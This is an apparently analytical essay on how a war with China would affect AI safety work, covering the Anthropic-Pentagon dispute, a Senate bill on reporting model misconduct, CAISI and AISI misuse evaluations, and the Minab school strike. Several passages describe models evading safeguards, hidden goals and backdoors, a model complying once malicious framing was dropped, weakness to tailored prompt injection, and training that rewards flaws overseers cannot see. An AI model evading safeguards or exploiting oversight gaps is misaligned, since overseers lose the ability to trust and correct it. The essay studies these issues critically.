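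That last point can support either side. If the Pentagon doesn't want to do these things, promising not to would give up little, and refusing to promise looks suspicious. But a general could reply that he doesn't know what he will need in a war with China, where jamming might cut a drone off from its human operator, and that he can't renegotiate a contract once the war starts. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former national security officials argued, in a brief supporting Anthropic, that the Pentagon has never explained how mass domestic surveillance could be lawful. If such surveillance is unlawful, "any lawful use" would already exclude it, and the disagreement would be about who interprets the law.

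The two sides disagree on what Anthropic forbids. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that the company bars using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which is otherwise favourable to the Pentagon's court victory, says Anthropic permits weapons development.

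### What the Pentagon bought instead

The label is weaker evidence about military demand than it looks, because Lin found that Hegseth wanted to make an example of a critic. The Pentagon's later purchases are more informative. In May it signed agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude, including all of the Maven work.

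Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He also said the Pentagon should never have relied on one model, because another company might take the lead in any month. These are ordinary reasons for choosing a supplier. Having several suppliers also protects against a hidden flaw in one model, provided the others don't share it. But Michael didn't claim that the replacements had fewer hidden goals or that anyone had checked.

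The military's use of Claude also counts against the stated fear of sabotage. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after the talks had collapsed. An officer who expected the vendor to disable the model mid-battle would have stopped using it, unless he thought fighting without it was worse. Either way, the Pentagon tolerated a model whose values it disliked while it needed the capability, and dropped it once it had others.

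The dispute therefore supports the prediction that a military would cut wider alignment, at least where a company's values go further than the law. It provides much less evidence about operator alignment. The Pentagon spoke of hidden biases and backdoors, which suggests that officials know buyers should fear them, but it did not show that it had found any. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" during the appeal hearing. The models that replaced Claude are also black boxes, so removing it did nothing to solve the problem that interpretability research is meant to solve.

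### A Senate bill on how models behave

A bill proposed in the Senate in October 2026 by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make some Pentagon suppliers report signs of poor operator alignment. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. They would have to tell the Pentagon about past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted without a prompt or behaved in other "concerning" ways.

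A company would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying conduct by the model within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. At least every 90 days, it would also have to certify that everything it had told the Pentagon was still accurate and complete.

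Companies often learn about a model's odd behaviour before their customers do, so the bill could give the navy information that its own tests would miss. But the seven days start only once the company knows the problem is material, and an engineer who sees the aid ignore an instruction once in 10,000 trials may spend months deciding whether that matters. Companies that investigate hard would also have more to report than companies that don't look.

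Banks presents the bill as a defence against insiders and foreign thieves, while Gillibrand talks about "guardrails" and catastrophic consequences for national security. The reporting rules suit both of them because hidden behaviour threatens a model's owner as well as everyone else. Vincent's account of the required reports does not mention models that carry out unlawful orders. A model that refused such an order might even be reported as behaving in a concerning way, depending on who wrote the report.

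### Models that outgrow their overseers

Most of the safety work a navy would pay for in a war concerns the models it has now. Some of this research might not help with systems more capable than the people who supervise them, which are the systems many alignment researchers care most about.

Suppose the aid drafts 100 battle plans and 20 contain a serious flaw. An experienced officer today spots 18 of the 20 and approves the other 82 plans, about 2% of which are flawed. A later version drafts plans so complicated that she spots only five of the 20 flawed ones. She approves 95, and about 16% of those are flawed. If the developers train the aid to produce plans like the ones she approved, they now reward it for flaws she can't see, so the training no longer teaches what she intends, even though the method is the same and she is as careful as before.

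*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK AI Security Institute, warns in general terms that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones. Some research is more likely to remain useful. A tool that traces which internal signals cause a decision doesn't depend on the officer understanding the whole plan, though a larger model may have many more signals to trace. Researchers and engineers also keep their skills when the model changes. But a patch that stops one version of the aid from exaggerating its confidence may be useless a few months later, especially if the Pentagon replaces its models as quickly as Hegseth wants.

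The military also has an interest in the longer-term problem of controlling much more capable systems, since a system that outwitted its commanders would be a disaster for them. But a two-year war gives the military no reason to fund a theory that might produce useful results in ten years. Funding for operator alignment could therefore rise overall while funding for this longer-term research fell.

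A reader asked AE Studio a version of this question: did the people above AICRAFT want more reliable versions of present language models, or ways to align systems that surpass humans? AE Studio replied that it wanted many kinds of ideas and set no limit on the approach. A two-week pilot seems unlikely to reveal much about systems that don't exist yet, although it might rule out a bad idea with little effort.

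### The Alignment Project

The British government has shown that a state can fund work on the longer-term problem out of concern for security. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new partners have since raised the total to £27 million. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications, so researchers proposed far more work than the project had money to fund.

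Several of the 60 projects have no obvious use on a warship in the next few years. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model it will produce. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying incentive theory to controlling AI systems. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception and hidden agendas.

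The UK AISI describes alignment research as work on AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Most of that is operator alignment, and a defence ministry could endorse all of it. But harmful side effects could include the deaths of fishermen, and a civilian institute is freer than a navy to count those deaths.

The project also gives some reason to doubt that companies selling to the military will abandon this research. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all signed the Pentagon's agreements in May, and all three back the Alignment Project, OpenAI with £5.6 million. Anthropic backs it too. Still, the project's £27 million is less than 2% of the Pentagon's budget request for Maven and its companion system, and the partners did not have to choose between funding alignment theory and supporting a fleet at war with China. A war could draw researchers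 as well as money away from the project, since a mathematician who can predict how a model will turn out would be useful to any ministry training one.

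## Evaluations for misuse

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the Alignment Project, also carries out misuse evaluations. In a war with China, ministers could justify some of these tests more easily than research on alignment theory. Testing whether a chatbot can guide an amateur through breaking into a port's control system would help protect the ships that use the port. Testing whether it can write love letters for a romance fraudster would help protect lonely people from fraud, but stopping those tests would not affect the military.

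War would probably affect misuse evaluations differently depending on whether they serve national defence. Tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, do serve it, and governments already pay for them. Defence officials have little reason to fund similar tests for fraud, harassment, sexual abuse imagery or self-harm.

The two groups overlap a little. A model that can pose convincingly as a bank's security team could trick a pensioner out of her savings or a sailor out of his password, so a test for one would detect some of the other. A foreign spy might also blackmail an officer with faked sexual images, but tests designed around officers and passwords would protect teenagers from such images only by chance.

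### Who runs the tests

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The government has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

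In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre: spreading American AI at home, promoting it abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. None is about fraud or self-harm, so the centre would have little work on those problems to cut in a war.

Much of what CAISI publishes concerns Chinese models. In May it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, although DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32%, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

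CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a model's refusals depend on how testers phrase a request. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests. But it never refused when testers left out the malicious framing and gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI measured only how willing and detailed those answers were, so a model that gave confident but useless instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave good ones. Z.ai lets anyone download the weights, so a determined user could remove the refusals.

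In July the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models did so in six and seven. On 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved about 20 times.

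The British institute has also measured how quickly such skills spread. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Two recent open models from China performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI doesn't claim to know whether open models will repeat the large jump that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April.

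Chemical and biological testing also continues. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. In October, Scale AI and the American centre published a benchmark called DualChem to help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A month later, NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

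NIST's new evaluation platform, AITE, is a separate project under a different division. Its first tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026), so it doesn't test for misuse.

The U.S. centre has a small budget despite its work on national security. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The intelligence agencies may spend much more on their own tests.

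### The June order and the Pentagon's technology chief

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It followed the debut of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic limited its release. The order was thus more a response to a new capability than to the war with Iran. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that under an earlier draft, companies could have submitted models for testing up to 90 days before release. Trump backed away from that draft after a last-minute push by David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

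Under the final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of classified tests of cyber skill, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and nothing in it authorises a licensing requirement. It covers only cyber skills, so a model wouldn't be covered just for being unusually helpful to somebody making a biological weapon.

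Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that companies have a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) reports that he wanted officials to have 30 days to examine such models, which might reveal weaknesses in power grids and hospitals. He credited OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" for agreeing.

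At the time, the Pentagon was defending in court its supply-chain label on Anthropic. Michael wants companies to restrict what strangers can do with a model, but he objects when they restrict the Pentagon's use of it. These positions are compatible, and a war would probably strengthen both.

### How a defensive test helps an attacker

A test that shows how a model could help an enemy also shows a government how the model could help its own forces. For example, a test might use a copy of a port's computer network, where an attacker has to get through four stages. If the model succeeds at them 90%, 80%, 50% and 90% of the time, and the stages are independent, the whole attack works about 32% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9).

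An American port manager who reads the results would strengthen the port's defenses against the third stage of the attack. If the model then completed that stage only 10% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 6% of the time. An American officer who wants to shut down a similar Chinese port could read the same results and assign a human expert to the third stage. If the expert raised the success rate at that stage to 90%, the whole attack would succeed 58% of the time.

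The testers wouldn't have to change their tests for the officer. They already switch off some of the American models' safeguards to see the most each model can do, which is also what he wants to know. Their work on Chinese models could help him too. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against prompt injection through emails and documents. Public attacks never worked, but the model withstood fewer rounds of tailored attacks than closed American models did. If the PLA built an AI agent on GLM-5.2, American hackers would want those results.

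War could make the tests more realistic. The simulated network in the Kimi K3 test had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. A commander planning a real attack would want to know how often the model gets caught, so he would have a reason to pay for a better simulation. Civilian testers could also use that simulation if he shared it with them.

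This shift is inferred from incentives rather than documented. Most of the June order concerns defence, and the order provides for conditions on how the government uses the models it receives early. But the NSA, which decides which models the order covers, also breaks into foreign networks. Tests of whether a model can make biological or chemical weapons would be harder to turn to attack, because the United States has renounced both by treaty and its forces have no lawful use for that ability.

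### What would happen to publication

Even without a war against China, administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Analysts doubted that the centre would keep sharing its findings if security agencies gained more control.

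The halt wasn't complete, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both dated July. But by November, Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre had also lost its permanent leader, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The draft guidance on uplift came out later that month, but it covers methods and provides little information about what any particular model can do.

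In a war with China, reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models might still appear, because they would embarrass a rival. The July reports also gave American models' scores for comparison, which a wartime government would probably remove. China's testers already withhold a lot. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by a Chinese research institute that found high risks in some Chinese models, but most of the reported results don't name the model.

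Secrecy would leave outsiders relying on developers' claims. Without CAISI's figures, for example, outsiders would have had less reason to doubt that DeepSeek's model was only two months behind. A hospital would also find it harder to judge how urgently to fix its network.

### What would happen to the advice to withhold a model

Testers who find that a model is dangerous can advise its developer to hold it back until defenders have fixed the flaws it exploits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expressed a similar priority when asked about the limited release of Mythos. He said the government should aim to protect its most critical systems when powerful models come out (Milken Institute transcript, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that developers were setting the pace more than the government was.

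Withholding a model limits misuse only for a time. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, had or would soon have capabilities like Mythos's.

A government at war would still want developers to withhold dangerous models from China and the public, but its own cyber units would use them. The Trump administration has already tried something similar by imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on what happened. Some lawmakers have since considered moving CAISI to another department, possibly the Department of War.

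The months that AISI sees as preparation time for defenders would also give attackers an opportunity. Suppose an American model finds a flaw in a web browser that people in both countries use. If the government has the flaw patched, Chinese naval offices will install the patch too. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to break into those offices, but American hospitals stay exposed. A Chinese model may also find the same flaw within months, which gives the government a reason to attack early. The June order creates some pressure to patch instead, because it put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute patches.

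Testers could still advise that nobody should build a certain model, but in a war, their evidence that it could disable a port would be an argument for building it.

### Whether consumers would stay protected

Consumer protections might survive without defence money. Companies could keep testing for harms to consumers because they fear lawsuits, want to keep customers or have to obey domestic law. Courts would still operate during a war, and schools would still refuse to buy a chatbot that encouraged pupils to hurt themselves.

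This is fairly convincing for self-harm. The injured person is usually the company's own user, the chat log records what the model wrote, and the family knows whom to sue. It is much less convincing for fraud, because the victim rarely knows which model wrote the message and the fraudster is the paying customer. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, there may be no company log. The same problem arises when a student makes sexual images of a classmate.

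Liability can also discourage testing. A company that measures how often its model encourages self-harm produces a document that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against it. The company will test anyway only if it expects courts to treat not knowing about the problem at least as harshly as knowing about it.

FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft contract clause that would let federal agencies test the AI they buy for safety, bias and truthfulness, among other things. The safety tests might cover self-harm, but agencies would be testing tools for government work, not the apps teenagers use on their phones.

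State AI laws in the US were under federal pressure before any war with China. The Week's *AI* reports that Trump threatened to sue states that tried to enforce their own AI laws, and Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the June order to one from December 2025 on overriding those laws. In a war, a company could also argue that state laws were slowing down a supplier to the fleet.

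The June order also directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including cases over other crimes they commit in the process. That priority covers a hacker who steals bank details but not a fraudster who only sends persuasive messages, although ordinary fraud law still applies to the fraudster. Prosecutors also act after somebody has lost money, whereas a test before release might have prevented the loss.

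Some of the people who test whether a model will assist with fraud could also test for cyberattacks, since both jobs involve getting the model to help with deception. A company with a large wartime contract might move them to cyberattack testing. It would still employ as many misuse testers as before, but fewer of them would be working to protect pensioners from fraud.

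## Evaluations for harm to civilians and society

When a navy tests whether its targeting aid would harm fishermen, most of the benefit goes to the fishermen. Suppose the test costs $2 million and would prevent ten strikes on fishing boats, each with a $100,000 missile. The navy would save only $1 million in missiles, so by its own accounts the test would lose money, however many people were aboard the boats. Because the fishermen neither buy nor use the targeting aid, and Chinese fishermen can't vote out an American government, the navy will count their losses only if someone makes it do so.

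The same problem arises with nonlethal harms. An agency that uses AI to search phone records benefits from finding more suspects, but a person it wrongly flags might lose a job or spend a night in jail. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would have protected such people, but the Pentagon wanted it removed.

Societal-harm evaluation seems to be the kind of safety work that a war is most likely to end. The closest test so far is a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian deaths, which officials cut before the war with Iran and partly restaffed for the campaign. Its staff found out who was near a target and, after a strike, who had died. They didn't evaluate AI models, but evaluating a model for harm to civilians would need the same checks.

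### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

In August 2021 a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. The next year the Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The staff were to map where civilians lived and moved before an operation, then investigate reported deaths afterwards and use the lessons in training. They also helped draw up "no strike" lists, checked that targets were military and suggested smaller weapons, as Michigan Public (2026) describes.

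Most of this ended in 2025, under Hegseth. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the mission was gone before the war with Iran and that most commands had at most one adviser left. The team at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten people to one.

Some of these sources had lost their jobs, but the Pentagon's inspector general reported findings in May 2026 that fit their account. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) says meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. By the end of 2025 the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 main objectives, according to Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and that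 the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm.

The staff had tried to save the programme by stressing its military value. Wes Bryant, one of its senior advisers, suggested renaming the centre the "Center for Precision Warfare". General Dan Caine, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in writing before his confirmation that commanders were seeing benefits from the programme. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that Hegseth cut the programme against the advice of senior officers. This complicates the premise that militaries pay for what they value, because many of the officers who would have used the work wanted it but didn't control the budget.

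It's harder to say how many people died because of the cuts. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). But US forces were also bombing more. ProPublica cites counts of 21 American strikes in Somalia in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. More strikes would probably have killed more civilians even with all 200 staff in place.

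### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while it was in session. President Trump blamed Iran without evidence. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible.

Reported death tolls range from at least 156 to 182. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes the most careful count, in which researchers identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168. WBOI cites reporting by Drop Site News that at least 156 people died, 120 of them children. Iranian figures are mostly higher but inconsistent. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* attributes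 a toll of at least 175 to state media. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182, while Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) gives 168 as Iran's figure for all the dead. Someone may have mistaken a total of 168 for a count of children.

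The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images found a wall between it and the base from 2015, a separate entrance by early 2016, and a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

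There was at least one more chance to catch the error. Three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab, that the target-development software repeatedly warned its users to recheck old intelligence, and that they ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to choose targets, and also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff.

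American forces made this sort of mistake long before they had AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on faulty intelligence and killed three Chinese citizens. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce "has been spread thin". *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the Kabul strike and the 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

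### What is known about AI's part

Maven had helped pick the campaign's targets. But a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the building hadn't already been on a list, since the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Planners also added hundreds of sites in the last weeks before the attack, and the Post couldn't establish whether the school was one of them.

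Officials' accounts have changed. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that ordinary human error was more probable. By October, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found an over-reliance on AI. The two accounts may be compatible. The officials in Bloomberg's report said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, but they didn't say that Maven had picked the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or any gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

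Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, think it is too narrow to ask whether AI misidentified the school. In their view, AI helped turn a bad record, which it had not created, into a strike faster than anyone could check it. They cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or 52 an hour. Their view is plausible, but an order for an overwhelming first assault would have left less time for checking even if people had drawn up the whole list by hand. To separate AI's effect from the order's, one would need to know how many stale records staff caught at the same pace without Maven.

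A fairly small evaluation before the war could have helped. Testers could have taken 200 sites whose use had changed, left the old labels in the database and counted how many the staff corrected with Maven and without it. If Maven had flagged 20 and the staff had assumed it would flag all 200, their commander would have known not to rely on it to catch old labels. Leaked accounts of the inquiry don't mention such a test. After the strike became public, Palantir built tools to look for the inconsistencies that had been missed, a source told Bloomberg.

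### The official inquiry

The White House promised on 10 March that the Pentagon would release a full report on the Iran school strike. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a mid-October Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reports that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers had told some staff that they would hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

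Congress has tried to force the Pentagon to release the report. The House committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand it over within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would never start if the Pentagon kept calling the investigation unfinished. The Senate committee's version would limit Hegseth's travel money until he releases the report, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). Neither clause was law in early December, when Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described the bill as near the end of negotiations. Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

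The Army investigated its own loss from the same weekend, when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the Army wrote a report of nearly 400 pages and in mid-November sent a general to brief at least three of the families, one of them for about three hours. The Army hasn't published that report either, and relatives complained that nobody had taken responsibility. But the United States had announced no compensation or other plans for the families in Minab, Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News told WBOI's interviewer.

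### What the refilled posts show

ProPublica reports that Central Command refilled "a handful" of its nine empty civilian-protection posts to help with the Iran campaign. So the war brought some of the work back, contrary to a simple prediction that it would be abandoned.

It brought back only a fraction, though. If a handful means four, the team had five people, half its old size, during the heaviest American bombing in years. US forces hit about 5,500 targets in the first 12 days. Five advisers splitting these evenly would each have had about 92 a day to check. The original ten would have had 46 each, still too many to check properly. Most of the useful work has to happen before the first strike. Former staff told ProPublica that under the old system it would have started months earlier, with maps of civilian life and an updated no-strike list. Advisers who join for the campaign can review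 the next day's targets but can't make up for the missed months of preparation.

The war has also changed how the Pentagon does this work. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the department scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant could help five people do the work of ten, but it could also make errors about civilian deaths that nobody has the time or the records to catch.

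In October Central Command hosted a symposium on reducing civilian harm, and Rose and Allam report that the backlash over civilian deaths may lead to a partial restoration of the programme. If that happens, it will be hard to credit the war alone, because the pressure came from journalists and members of Congress who could investigate and complain after more than 100 children died. In a war with China, secrecy would probably be tighter, and a fishing boat sunk at night leaves reporters less evidence than a school that has been hit.

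### Cuts that needed no war

Governments had already narrowed civilian AI safety work before the war with Iran. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement ruled out a focus on freedom of speech and did not list bias among the institute's priorities.

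The American changes were more explicit. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the outside researchers who work with the American institute. NIST had previously asked them to help find and fix discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth. It dropped that request, along with work on labelling AI-generated content, and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and focused it on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In July the AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

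American officials objected to what they saw as censorship and ideology, while British ministers talked about security and economic growth. Neither government gave war as a reason. If the US government is not testing AI for discrimination during a war over Taiwan, the lack of testing may therefore have little to do with the war.

The British case also suggests how some of this work could survive. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still covered political persuasion and people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Research on persuasion is easy to defend as security work because a foreign government could use AI to sway voters. A security institute would find it harder to justify to a wartime treasury studying lonely people's attachment to chatbots, or a model that turns down more loan applications from one ethnic group.

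### Hanford

One wartime plant handled the radiation risk to its workers very differently from the risk to its neighbours. From late 1944, the Hanford site in Washington State produced plutonium for American atomic bombs. Its managers limited workers to 0.1 roentgen of radiation a day and gave them film badges to measure it. But the plant extracted the plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine-131 through the stacks. The iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland, settled on pasture, and children downwind took it in with their milk.

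The managers could have reduced the releases simply by storing the fuel for longer. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so an extra 32 days would have cut the iodine to a sixteenth. It would also have delayed the plutonium, which the Army wanted as fast as possible. A later federal study estimated that the plant released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 through 1947. Releases fell after the war, largely because the plant stored its fuel for longer. Most of the neighbours learned of the releases only in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of records.

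The managers showed some concern for people outside the fence by trying to dissolve fuel when the wind would disperse the gas. Scientists at the time also understood much less about iodine in milk than they did later. A federal study, completed in 2002, of 3,440 people who had lived nearby as young children found no evidence that higher doses had led to more thyroid disease, but the managers could not have known that in 1945. They enforced a strict limit for workers, whose illness would have slowed the plant, while accepting large releases over people who didn't know that the plant made plutonium.

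A navy might likewise test its AI carefully for errors that endanger the crew but tolerate errors that endanger people outside, especially if testing for the latter delayed the system and the people outside had no way to find out.

### Military reasons to protect civilians

There is a serious case that an armed force should fund this work out of self-interest. According to Military Times, the inspector general found that officials on the Joint Staff and in the commands linked the civilian-harm programme to mission success. Chatham House argues that militaries would benefit from rules on AI targeting because such rules could reduce errors that send weapons to the wrong place.

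Wasted munitions are the easiest part to quantify. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, lists them among the costs of the cuts, according to Al Jazeera. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) puts the munitions that US forces had used against Iran by 29 June at $22.3 billion. A former adviser told ProPublica that the civilian-harm mission had a $7 million budget when he joined in 2024. If such advisers had prevented the waste of 0.1% of those munitions, they would have saved $22 million, about three times that budget. The argument is strongest for expensive weapons. A Tomahawk costs roughly $2 million, so preventing one wrong launch would pay for the whole test on fishing boats, while it would take 100 prevented launches of a $20,000 drone to save the same amount.

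Civilian deaths can also reduce public support for a military. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, uses the term "insurgent math" for the idea that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. That number is a rule of thumb from a war in which American troops depended on local people. Ships in the Taiwan Strait don't depend on Chinese fishing villages in that way, but killing fishermen could still harden Chinese opinion against a ceasefire. The United States would also want the support of Taiwan's people and of neutral countries.

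Allies could also impose conditions. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would need bases in Japan and probably the Philippines, and either government could object to strikes from its soil that killed civilians. A Dutch air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015 killed at least 70 civilians and became a political scandal in the Netherlands when the Dutch role was revealed four years later. After an experience like that, an ally might ask how an American AI system chose its targets before sending aircraft, though it might not if it were under missile attack.

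The law of war is the broadest of these protections, because it applies even where an attacker loses nothing by killing civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated data in Minab shows a failure to do so. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that the standard could weaken if commanders come to judge what is "feasible" by the pace that AI has made normal. Critics of the civilian-harm programme argued that the law's targeting rules already protect civilians and that extra oversight might make commanders hesitate. The Pentagon's civilian protection centre still exists because Congress required it by statute, but it isn't operating, and Bryant told ProPublica that it "has no mission or mandate or budget".

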